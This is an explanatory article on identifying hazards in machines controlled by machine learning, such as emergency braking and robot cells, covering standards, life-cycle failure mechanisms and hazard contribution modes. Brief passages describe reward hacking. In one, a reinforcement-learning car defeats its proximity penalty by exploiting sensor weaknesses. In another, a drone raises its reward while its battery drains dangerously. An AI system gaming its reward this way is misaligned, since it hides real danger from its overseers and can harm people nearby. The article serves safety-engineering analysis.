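# Identifying Hazards in Machines Controlled by Machine Learning: Failure Mechanisms, Methods of Analysis and the Choice of Safeguards

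## What counts as a hazard when a machine is controlled by machine learning?

In hazard identification, safety engineers list the ways a machine could hurt someone before they choose safeguards such as fences, alarms or speed limits. This has become harder as machines take on software that nobody wrote line by line. A manager at the testing company TÜV Rheinland Taiwan warned that traditional testing rules are no longer enough as AI moves from car entertainment systems into steering and braking (Shu, 2026, *Rethinking road safety*).

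Such cars are one kind of cyber-physical system, a machine or plant in which software senses and acts on physical processes. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives surgical robots, self-driving cars and the smart electricity grid as examples. A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, rather than being written out by a programmer.

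Two machines serve as examples. The first is automatic emergency braking, which AAA, the American motorists' association, describes as a system that detects an impending collision and brakes if the driver does not respond in time. Its software receives camera images and often radar signals, and a learned component detects pedestrians. The second is a factory robot cell in which an industrial arm works without a full fence around it. A camera covers the floor, a learned component determines whether a person is within the arm's reach, and if so, the controller slows or stops the arm.

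### How training produces a controller

In supervised learning, people label a large set of examples, such as street images with a box drawn around each pedestrian. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model, typically a neural network, until its outputs closely match the labels. The trained model recognises things, and engineers usually add ordinary code to turn it into a controller, for instance a rule that applies the brakes when a recognised pedestrian is too close for the current speed.

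Imitation learning replaces the labels with recorded actions. A human drives the car or guides the robot arm, and training brings the model's commands close to the human's in the same situations. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) discusses a 2016 experiment by Bojarski and colleagues in which a network turned raw sensor data into steering commands, with no separate stage for finding lanes or planning a path.

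Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, without needing examples of correct behaviour. The software tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after them, such as points for progress or a penalty for a near miss. Training makes the actions that led to high total reward more likely. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), this can produce highly effective controllers for complex machines, but it can also produce unstable behaviour that ends in crashes.

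### The basic terms, shown on emergency braking

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons". Some other standards also include damage to property. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as harm only if it is severe enough. A pedestrian's broken leg is harm. If a car brakes needlessly on an empty street, the jolt is not harm, but the same jolt could lead to harm on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

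A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. In the braking example, the car is closing on a person and nothing is slowing it. The driver may still brake and the person may still jump back, so the collision is a possible consequence of the hazard, not the hazard itself. Some standards nevertheless list collisions among their examples of hazards. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) follows the safety engineer Ericson in treating a hazard as a "before" state that turns into an accident. This convention is more useful because a safeguard has to act before the impact. The definition covers the whole system because a wrong label inside a computer can injure someone only if it affects a physical part, such as the brakes of a moving car or the motors of a robot arm.

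A failure occurs when a part stops doing what its design requires, such as when a camera cable breaks, a brake pump seizes or a program crashes. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design that can cause unsafe behaviour even though nothing is broken. The circumstance in the world that brings about this behaviour is called the triggering condition.

Tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, provide a clear example. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes how researchers moved an adult-sized dummy across a dark test track in front of three 2023 car models travelling at 25 mph, varying the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much like a road worker's outfit, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow under any of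 the three lighting levels. The Subaru Forester stopped in every trial but one, in which it slowed by 82%.

Darkness alone cannot explain the result, because under the brightest lighting the Mazda slowed by 84% on average for a dummy in plain black but did not slow for the same dummy with strips. Nothing suggests that any part had broken. The functional insufficiency is the system's inability to respond to a person marked by moving strips, and the triggering condition is such a person crossing at night. IIHS does not know why the two systems performed poorly. It tested complete cars, so the trained recogniser, the sensors or the braking logic could be responsible.

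If a car failed to brake for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, an engineer would look for the failure mechanism, the chain of causes by which a learned component contributes to a hazard. The chain might begin with training images that contained few people in reflective strips. The network then classifies the bright moving pattern as something other than a person, so the braking software receives no pedestrian detection and sends no brake command, and the car keeps its speed. Quite different chains could lead to the same hazard.

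The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. If a manufacturer designed its braking for unlit roads at 25 mph, the reflective strips expose a gap inside the domain. If the domain were daylight only, night driving would lie outside it, and something or someone would have to prevent people from relying on the system after dark. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that engineers have traditionally relied on the operator to stay within the domain, as when a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce the limit itself. The National Academies note that the detector it uses to do this may also depend on learned vision, in which case the detector has errors of its own.

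### The missing specification

In ordinary safety engineering, engineers identify hazards, write safety requirements to address them, design parts to meet those requirements, and test the finished parts against them. This works well for a brake pump because engineers can specify the pressure it must reach and the time it may take, and a pump that misses either target has failed. Salay and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that each component's behaviour is fully specified, so that engineers can trace every piece of the implementation back to the hazard it is supposed to prevent when they argue that the system is safe.

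Salay and colleagues, building on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, think that functions such as pedestrian recognition may be impossible to specify in full, because people grasp a category like "pedestrian" partly through examples and only partly through rules. A partial rule, such as a requirement that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall, can filter out some false detections. But no list of such rules would include a child on a scooter, a man carrying a mattress and a road worker in reflective strips while excluding statues and posters. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) observe in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that if someone could write the full specification, there might be no reason to use machine learning at all.

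The training data then take the place of the specification. In the standard formulation that Varshney and Alemzadeh set out, training looks for the function $f$ with the smallest average error $E(f)$ over $n$ examples:

$$E(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here each $x$ is an input such as an image, the $y$ with the same number is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the mismatch between that answer and the model's output. The penalty is usually an abstract distance that contains no information about who gets hurt. Rare cases also have little effect on the average. If one training image in 10,000 shows a person in reflective strips, getting every such image wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to a model's error rate. Where the data contain no examples, the output depends on the assumptions built into the model. The National Academies point out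 that nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so a specification by data is always incomplete, and safety depends on the hope that the component's response to an in-between case will also be in between.

This makes failure harder to define. Engineers install a learned component knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. When it misses a pedestrian, it has made an error, but it may still be performing as well as its acceptance tests predicted.

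Engineers who lack a specification will also find it hard to inspect a learned component the way they would review a colleague's code. Learned models consist of up to trillions of interacting parameters, according to Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) in *What's Really Different with AI?*, and a slight change in the input can change the output significantly. Retraining on slightly different data can also rearrange the internal structure, so that an earlier inspection loses much of its value. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the techniques ISO 26262 lists for individual software units do not apply to a learned component. One example is the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a neural network.

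Nolte and colleagues nevertheless think that engineers blame machine learning for too much. In their worked example, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a hidden pedestrian who is about to step out from between two of them. The car's functional insufficiency is that it cannot predict the behaviour of people who are out of view. This stems from a gap in the requirements, which do not state that hidden areas may contain pedestrians. Software written entirely by hand would have the same gap, because the car operates in an open world, where designers cannot foresee every situation.

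They are right about that case, where the remedy begins outside the network with a better requirement, which then leads to better training data. Their argument is weaker for the reflective strips. "Brake for pedestrians" was presumably already among the requirements for those cars. If the recogniser was at fault, the error lay in how it matched sensor data to the word "pedestrian". Training is supposed to produce that match, and no one can check it line by line.

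### ISO 26262 and harm without malfunction

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, is based on the older view of what goes wrong. First published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2011, it limits hazards to potential sources of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour of the item", where the item is the system under study. It defines malfunctioning behaviour as a "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent". In practice, according to *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020), analysts assume that the item has lost one of its functions and that every sufficiently independent system still works, then trace the effect on the whole vehicle. For emergency braking, they would consider a car that does not brake when it should.

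This suited conventional cars, where the danger usually came from a malfunctioning subsystem. It also rests on the assumption, which Koopman and Widen make explicit, that a system will be safe if it implements its design intent perfectly.

Salay and colleagues challenged the definition in 2017. Their main example was how drivers respond to automation. Suppose an automated steering function works exactly as designed, but over months the driver comes to overestimate it, stops monitoring the steering and loses practice. When the function reaches its limits, the driver cannot respond in time. The standard already required engineers to deal with foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues thought that label too simple, because automation itself changes how people behave and erodes their skill. Harm can therefore arise without malfunction or misuse. They recommended broadening the definition to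 cover harm from complex interactions between people and vehicles, and observed that a note in the standard already used the more general wording "potential source of harm".

Besides errors in learned components, they considered a car trained by reinforcement learning that avoids its penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors, so that the sensors don't register how close it is. They traced this behavior to a fault in the reward function and concluded that the existing definition covers it. In their view, an incorrect output is the same type of failure in a learned component as in any other software.

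*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) argues that the definition applies to automated driving without change, because malfunctioning behaviour includes unintended behaviour as well as failures. Whether behaviour counts as unintended then depends on how "design intent" is read. The Honda and the Mazda malfunctioned in front of the reflective strips if the intent was to brake for pedestrians, but not if it was to install a recogniser with a known error rate. A complete specification would decide between these readings, but a learned component has none. The definition does not cover the complacent driver on either reading, so the objection does not refute the central example of Salay and colleagues.

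ISO has kept the standard limited to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The second edition (ISO, 2018) dropped a sentence that had excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems, but did not change this scope, and neither does the working draft of the next edition, on which ISO closed comments in March 2026. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that ISO 21448's definition of a hazard depends on the undefined term "hazardous behaviour", which readers can interpret only by going back to "hazard". They proposed returning to the plain "potential source of harm".

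The plain wording helps whoever lists the hazards because it leaves the cause open. Causes can be hard to classify even when the evidence is available. For example, a sensor that drifts out of calibration as it ages may fall under either standard, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Nolte and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers first describe the vehicle's dangerous behaviour, and only then determine whether a broken part, a weak sensor, a learned component or a missing requirement caused it.

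Engineers have three main families of methods for this search. The first is bottom-up failure tables, in which they list how each component can fail and trace the effects up to the whole machine. The second uses guide words such as "no", "more" or "late", which they combine with a property of the system, so that "braking" becomes "no braking" or "late braking". The third is an analysis of the control loop, in which they take each command the controller can give and work out when giving it, or leaving it out, would be unsafe.

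## What can go wrong at each stage of building and running a learned controller?

A failure mechanism can begin long before the machine moves, when someone picks training images, writes a reward or orders a cheaper chip. Pereira and Thomas (2020) listed such mechanisms in *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, using a driverless transport vehicle on a factory floor as their example. They added a requirements stage to the start of the life cycle described by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, which runs from data management through model learning and verification to deployment. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that developed a person detector for industrial settings, also organises its advice by life cycle stage, using the stages in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

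The list has 22 entries, given here in plainer words:

| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Incomplete definition of the data; wrong objective function; unsuitable performance measure; incomplete test requirements; unsuitable limits for safe operation |
| Data management | Inadequate distribution; too few examples; bias; irrelevant data; poor quality, including wrong labels |
| Model development | Unsuitable model; bias from the algorithm; unsuitable parameters or training settings; performance measure that does not match the requirements; error rate; lack of interpretability |
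| Testing | Incomplete tests; unrepresentative test set |
| Deployment | Differences between computing platforms; changed operating environment; undetected wrong outputs; continued learning |

### Requirements

The objective function is the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes, such as the total reward in reinforcement learning or the average error in supervised learning. Pereira and Thomas note that a wrong objective does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, since better training only brings the model closer to the wrong goal. Often the objective is wrong because the designer has left something out. An objective that covers only one task in a large environment gives no weight to anything else in that environment.

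*CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for planning a car's path, uses a very simple reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the path is free of collisions} \\ -1 & \text{if there is a collision} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the car's progress relative to an expert's path, capped at 1. The designers used only two terms because more reward signals complicate training. They kept progress because a planner rewarded only for avoiding collisions could creep along. But the formula gives the same reward for passing a cyclist at ten centimetres as at a metre and a half, so training favours the wider pass only if close passes sometimes end in a crash. The penalty is also the same for scraping a bollard as for hitting a child. A planner could earn nearly full reward in the simulator and still frighten or endanger people on a real street.

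More elaborate rewards can go wrong too. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers first rewarded a simulated car for every second it kept moving. The car learned to avoid collisions but drove too cautiously, so they rewarded high speed instead. A policy may also exploit a loophole in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns its reward by hovering near the users it serves while its battery drains to a dangerous level. The reward keeps rising, so engineers can only notice the problem if they log the battery charge and other real measures separately.

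Engineers then judge the trained model by a performance measure, which they also choose at the requirements stage. One common measure is recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 people, 100 of whom use wheelchairs, and the detector misses 30 of the wheelchair users and 70 of the other 9,900 people:

$$\text{overall recall} = \frac{9{,}830 + 70}{10{,}000} = 99\% \qquad \text{recall for wheelchair users} = \frac{70}{100} = 70\%$$

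A detector that missed every wheelchair user and nobody else would also score 99%, so a requirement of 99% overall recall guarantees nothing for this group. Measuring recall separately for each group solves that problem, but the samples become small. A test set of 1,000 people with the same mix has only ten wheelchair users. Even if the detector finds all ten, its true miss rate for them could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

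*ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for devices that warn visually impaired or distracted pedestrians of obstacles, reports recall for each class for this reason. People and cars make up 36.2% of the objects in its test set, and a model could have strong overall recall while missing every fire hydrant. A false alarm from such a device only makes it vibrate needlessly, whereas after a miss the user walks into something. False alarms matter more in a car, where they can cause hard braking in front of a lorry.

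The groups that matter are not always obvious in advance. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on pedestrians in different poses and found that hiding the joints of the lower body worsened detection more than hiding the upper body or head. In a robot cell, a pallet could hide the lower body of a worker standing behind it.

Even a measure broken down by group can leave out how bad the failures are. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports on three driving policies that were trained in one simulated town and tested in four others. The policy called DriveVLM-RL had the lowest success rate, at 5.8% against 6.8% and 14.3% for the other two, but its average speed in a crash was 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for the others. None of the three is close to fit for road use, but ranking them by success rate would put the policy with the lowest crash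 speed last.

### Data

Distribution shift is a difference between a component's training data and the data it receives in use. The National Academies describe a drone-racing controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat human champions but lost easily to them after the track changed slightly.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, measured how unfamiliar situations affect recent driving models in the simulator CARLA. They built 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same road and traffic, but one also contained something absent from the standard scenarios, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. The success rate of seven learned models fell by 22.8% on average, and SimLingo's fell from 79% to 55%. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data lost only 1.8%, which confirms that a competent driver could complete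 the altered routes.

Recognition errors explained only some of the failures. The model TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it has nothing to recognise, yet it lost 31.8% of its success rate, more than any model that worked from sensors. Gerstenecker and colleagues think it had overfitted to the particular sizes and locations of the obstacles in its training data. They do not argue that their figures carry over directly to real roads, but the result is a reason to doubt that better sensors would solve the problem.

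Tests on recordings of real traffic gave similar results. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only in Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% there and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. This is a severe test because people in Singapore drive on the left, and the Boston rate may be misleadingly low if the planner was tested on streets it had trained on.

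Rare cases are the extreme form of an inadequate distribution. Pereira and Thomas distinguish corner cases, which are infrequent combinations of conditions, from edge cases, in which a combination makes the system behave unexpectedly. Ordinary driving data is very unbalanced. In *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, Karjol and Hanna (2026) report that the 100,000 images of the dataset BDD100K include about 714,000 labelled cars but only 91,000 pedestrians and 3,000 motorcycles. Their best detector scored 0.685 for pedestrians and 0.503 for motorcyclists on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms. Scarcity probably explains only part of the difference, as some objects are also harder to recognise than others.

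Pooling datasets can still leave too few examples of rare cases. *SearchAD* (2026) defines 90 rare classes that matter for driving, and only one of the datasets it draws on contains at least one example of each. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 driving datasets and still had too few rare scenes. Objects such as police officers and geese hardly ever appeared.

Standard detectors often misclassify wheelchairs as pedestrians or cyclists, according to *Semantic-Drive* (2025). Because the car has still detected someone, an overall count of missed people would not include this error. But the software then predicts the person's movement from the wrong class. It might predict that the person will move at a cyclist's speed or be able to step back onto the kerb, and the car might brake too late as a result.

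A labelling error leaves the right image in the dataset with the wrong label. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, training treats that patch of the image as background and penalises the model for detecting the person. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had four widely used datasets relabelled, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. In KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348.

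That 60% increase overstates the problem somewhat, because many of the added objects were tiny, partly hidden or in regions that the original annotators had deliberately set aside. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that the new annotators had classified with high agreement, KITTI lacked labels for 961, or 2.4% of the original count, and another 5.5% had badly placed boxes. Missing a tiny pedestrian still matters, though, because one who looks tiny is usually far away and a moving car is about to get closer. An earlier study by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), re-checked part of KITTI for pedestrians alone and found 1,567 where the original labels had 896.

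Wrong labels also distort the tests. The detector YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels and 26.7 against the corrected ones. It had apparently learned to ignore the kinds of objects that the annotators had omitted. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that can search for objects by name, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the corrected labels, probably because some of the detections previously counted as false alarms were real objects. The models' ranking changed little on most datasets, so a team can often use flawed labels to choose between detectors, but not to estimate how many people the chosen detector will miss.

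Bias in the training data includes accidental associations. If every worker in the training images for a robot cell wears an orange vest, the model may learn to detect vests rather than people. The robot arm might then fail to slow down when a visitor in a grey suit approaches.

### Model development

A model can be too small for its task. Pereira and Thomas say this happens partly because limited computing power leads developers to restrict the model's complexity. Karjol and Hanna trained one detector with 43.7 million parameters and smaller ones with 11.2 million on the same images. The smaller ones did worse for every group of road users, scoring about 0.61 for pedestrians and 0.44 for motorcyclists. Training a small model to imitate the large one (knowledge distillation) did not close the gap.

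Training settings are a less visible source of hazards. Karjol and Hanna changed a single weight in the training formula of one small model from 1.0 to 0.5, and the share of its detections that were false alarms fell from 35% to 25%, while recall stayed at 42%. A team that looked only at recall could have chosen either setting, but its cars would have braked unnecessarily more often with the weight at 1.0.

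The list also includes the error rate itself, which is estimated from a finite sample and may differ in operation. Pereira and Thomas add that a model can fail silently, meaning that its output is wrong but happens not to affect the machine. Suppose the camera software in a robot cell misses a worker while the arm is at rest. Nobody gets hurt, and unlike a broken camera cable, the error produces no fault code, so the engineers have no reason to add the situation to their list of dangerous scenarios. The software can make the same error later while the arm is moving towards the worker, so months without an incident are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

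### Testing

Pereira and Thomas distinguish between having too few tests and having plenty of tests but the wrong mix of situations. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found a serious case of the wrong mix in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. Its scenes come from recorded drives in four cities, and 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

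To find out how much this overlap matters, they divided the recordings again so that training and test places hardly overlapped. They trained each model once on the original division and once on the new one, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The first version's only systematic advantage was that it had often trained on other drives through the same places. Without this advantage, three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100, and a model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

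A few points may sound harmless, but most of the loss came from scenes in which the plan failed completely, for example by leaving the road:

| Model | Complete failures, trained on the original division | Complete failures, trained on separate places |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| DrivoR | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Latent TransFuser | 12.1% | 15.1% |

The most plausible explanation is that the models had memorized the test locations. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive from the original training set had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the original data split even predicted roads that no camera could see.

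Löwens and colleagues had earlier concluded that memorised locations were an unlikely explanation for driving performance, after removing Pittsburgh from the training data and seeing no drop in DrivoR's score on a benchmark with partly re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with two other models on the original recordings, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Poh and colleagues leave open whether the effect survives re-rendering, but their evidence is strong for the original recordings, which most developers use to report their scores.

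How much the overlap matters for safety depends on where the machine will work. A transport vehicle used only in one factory hall benefits from having learned the layout of that hall, at least until the shelving is rearranged. A car maker that sells across a continent needs the figures from unfamiliar places.

### Deployment

Developers train networks on powerful servers, but the finished machine may carry a small chip with little memory. To make the network fit, engineers often convert its numbers from 32 bits to 8, which is called quantisation. When Karjol and Hanna did this to their large detector, its overall score fell by 23% and its recall fell from 55% to about 42%. The small detectors lost only about 6% of their score. The large detector therefore went from best to worst, and a team that had chosen it on its score before conversion would have installed the worst model. The experiment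 covered one family of detectors on a desktop graphics card, and other models may lose more or less accuracy.

In that case a routine accuracy check would have revealed the loss. *Recti-Q* (2026) describes a less noticeable effect, in which compressed models keep most of their accuracy on familiar images but degrade disproportionately when the images are corrupted or come from a new setting. A converted model could then pass an accuracy check on clean images and misread a stop sign in the rain. If engineers keep the large model instead, its slower processing creates another hazard, because a car at 60 mph travels more than five metres in 200 milliseconds.

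The operating environment can also change after installation. Pereira and Thomas name three causes: a fault in a subsystem that supplies the inputs, an attacker, and changes in the surroundings or in how people behave. For example, someone might knock a robot cell's camera out of position. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested, in simulation, models that control a robot arm from camera images and spoken-style instructions. The three models whose test runs followed the official protocol most closely completed 96.5% to 97.9% of the standard tasks. With the camera viewpoint changed, they completed 71%, 64% and 45%. Changes in lighting had little effect, and success rates stayed above 94%. A general statement that a controller is "robust" is therefore very little help in predicting how it will perform after its camera is moved.

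Engineers often try to catch wrong outputs in use by making the machine slow down or stop when the model's confidence falls below a set limit. If the limit is too low, the machine acts on outputs it should have rejected. The confidence figures may also be poor. Penquitt and colleagues compared the class probabilities of six detectors with the judgements of human annotators on everyday photographs. On a scale from 0% (identical probabilities) to 100% (no overlap), the average distance between them ranged from 25% to 75% for objects that the detectors had located correctly.

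Some machines continue to learn during operation. Pereira and Thomas describe a car that trained on a balanced dataset and then drives only in the dark. Because it keeps learning from night driving without supervision, it may gradually get worse at driving by day. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* documents a related kind of forgetting in driving models that developers had trained further for a new purpose.

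But adaptation can also reduce the danger from distribution shift. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports that when the planner from Boston adapted while operating in Singapore, its collision rate fell in all three districts, from 0.45% to 0.25% in one and from 0.51% to 0.47% in another. These figures cover only the places the planner was adapting to, so engineers would have to test the adapted planner in Boston again to look for the loss that Pereira and Thomas fear.

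### Causes listed as hazards

A hazard, as defined earlier, is a state of the whole system, such as an arm moving at full speed with a person within reach. Hardly any of the 22 entries fit this definition. "Too few examples" describes a project, which can endanger people only once its result is installed in a machine. Undetected wrong outputs are closer to hazards, but they are states of the software, and whether they matter depends on what the machine is doing. Pereira and Thomas concede that a lack of interpretability may not be a hazard, but include it because of its influence.

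Ganesh Pai (2019) had noticed the same confusion in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft and Harvard that lists "incomplete testing" next to reward hacking and distribution shift. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai observed that some entries were failure modes of software components, while others belonged to the steps of developing them and "would be potential causes or mechanisms for the former". Pai asked whether it was common to combine the two.

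The taxonomy's definition supports the objection. Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Incomplete testing lets an existing weakness go unnoticed but does not itself produce an outcome.

Mixing causes with hazards makes risk difficult to assess. Engineers have to ask how severe the harm could be, and they cannot answer that for "wrong labels" until they work out whether the model will miss a parked car or a child. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and a list of development errors cannot show whether a risk is acceptable. *Failure Modes in ML* (Ladkin, 2019), which discusses the same taxonomy, warns that AI safety researchers mean something different by "safety".

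The mixture also leads to double counting. An unsuitable performance measure appears under requirements, where someone chooses it, and again under model development, where it takes effect. Incomplete tests and badly set confidence limits appear twice for the same reason. The overlap that Poh and colleagues found in NAVSIM would fit under data management, as a bad division of the dataset, or under testing. This repetition is reasonable in a guide to the life cycle, but the number of entries does not measure the number of dangers. A team that has dealt with every entry still cannot conclude that its machine is safe, because even a carefully built detector misses some people, and the machine needs a way to cope when it does.

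A strict list of hazards, however, would be of little use to the people who collect the data. "The car closes on a pedestrian without braking" is a single hazard, and nearly every mechanism described above could cause it. A list of causes gives each team something to check while changes are still easy to make. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft used their taxonomy to revise its development process, giving engineers who build machine-learning systems a guide to the threats they should consider before deployment.

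It seems best to keep both lists and connect them. For each cause, engineers would write down the wrong output it could produce and the dangerous state that could follow. For instance, missing labels for distant pedestrians could lead to late detections, which could leave a car closing on a person without braking. A cause that nobody can link to a dangerous state may be a quality problem rather than a safety problem. Later methods, including the hazard contribution modes of Smith, Denney and Pai and guide words adapted to the stages of development, help with parts of this work. The output is the hardest part of the chain to judge in isolation, because the same missed detection can be harmless when a robot arm is at rest and fatal when it is moving.

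## How does a wrong or even a right output become a dangerous movement?

The output of a learned component might be a label, a distance or a steering angle. Smith and colleagues classify the ways it can lead to a hazard with two questions. The first is whether the output was expected, meaning that the component performs in use as it did when its developers validated it, known errors included. The second is whether the output was accurate, meaning close to a reference. In supervised learning the reference is the correct answer, and in reinforcement learning it is the action with the highest reward. The four combinations are their hazard contribution modes:

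| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance to old markings that road workers have removed, and steers the car into the next lane | The system places the lane edge farther away than it is, because developers did not allow for sensor errors, and the car drifts across it |
| Unexpected | An unmanned aircraft takes the action its training rewarded, and turns into the path of another aircraft | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

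In the aircraft example, the controller has learned through reinforcement learning to avoid collisions by banking left, which works in many encounters. Then an aircraft with a human pilot appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. The human pilot does so, but the unmanned aircraft banks left. Because they face each other, both turn towards the same side.

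The aircraft's output was the best one available by the standard used in training, but it was wrong for the situation. Salay and colleagues treat every failure of a learned component as an incorrect output. Their view covers this failure only if "incorrect" is judged by the situation and not by the training standard.

The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Whether the lane-keeping output counts as accurate depends on what the labellers of the training images were asked to mark. The output is right if they were asked to mark painted lines, but wrong if they were asked to mark the lane that drivers should use. Whether an event counts as expected also depends on what the developers know, so a team that had never thought of roadworks would put the same event in the bottom row. Smith and colleagues see little conceptual difference between the rows, which matter mainly for choosing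 between prevention and detection during operation. They offer the modes as a guide to thinking and do not test them on a real system.

### Accuracy, requirements and safety

The paper's more useful point is that an output faces three separate tests: whether it is accurate, whether it meets the component's requirement, and whether it stays within the safety threshold. The paper illustrates this with errors of five magnitudes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Developers call an estimate accurate if it is within 2 metres of the true distance, and the requirement allows an error of up to 5 metres. The braking software is set to stop the vehicle 1 metre short of the pedestrian, so an overestimate of more than 1 metre is unsafe.

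| Error | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m too short | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 m too long | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 m too long | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 m too long | No | Yes | No |
| 8 m too long | No | No | No |

The third row is the expected and accurate mode, and the last two rows are the expected mode with error. An estimate 8 metres too short would fail the requirement, but the car would only stop early, which is harmless unless a lorry is close behind. Averaging the errors in metres hides these differences, because the first and fourth rows count the same.

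A careful team would derive the requirement from the safety threshold, which should prevent the cases in the third and fourth rows. But the threshold is a property of the whole machine. It changes with speed, road surface and the distance to the next vehicle, while a component's requirement is usually a fixed number. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold is a simplification and that some tasks would need a more complicated boundary. Engineers have to trace the component's output through the control loop to find that boundary.

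### From a missed detection to a collision

In a car that brakes for pedestrians, the detector examines each camera image, and a tracker links detections from successive images to estimate where each person is going. A planner then chooses a speed and a path, the brakes and steering carry them out, and the car's movement changes the next image. An error anywhere in this loop delays the correct response, and the faster the car is moving, the farther it travels during the delay.

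A car travelling at $v$ = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at $a$ = 6 m/s² needs about 33 metres to stop. If the detector recognises the person $t$ = 0.5 seconds late, the car covers another 10 metres first:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vt = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} + 20 \times 0.5 \approx 33 + 10 = 43 \text{ m}$$

Suppose the person is standing 35 metres ahead. Without the delay, the car stops with less than 2 metres to spare. The half-second delay leaves only 25 metres for braking, and the car hits the person at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Stronger brakes shorten only the braking distance. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) uses a deceleration of 7.72 m/s² from the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, which would reduce the braking distance to 26 metres, but the car would still travel 10 metres during the delay.

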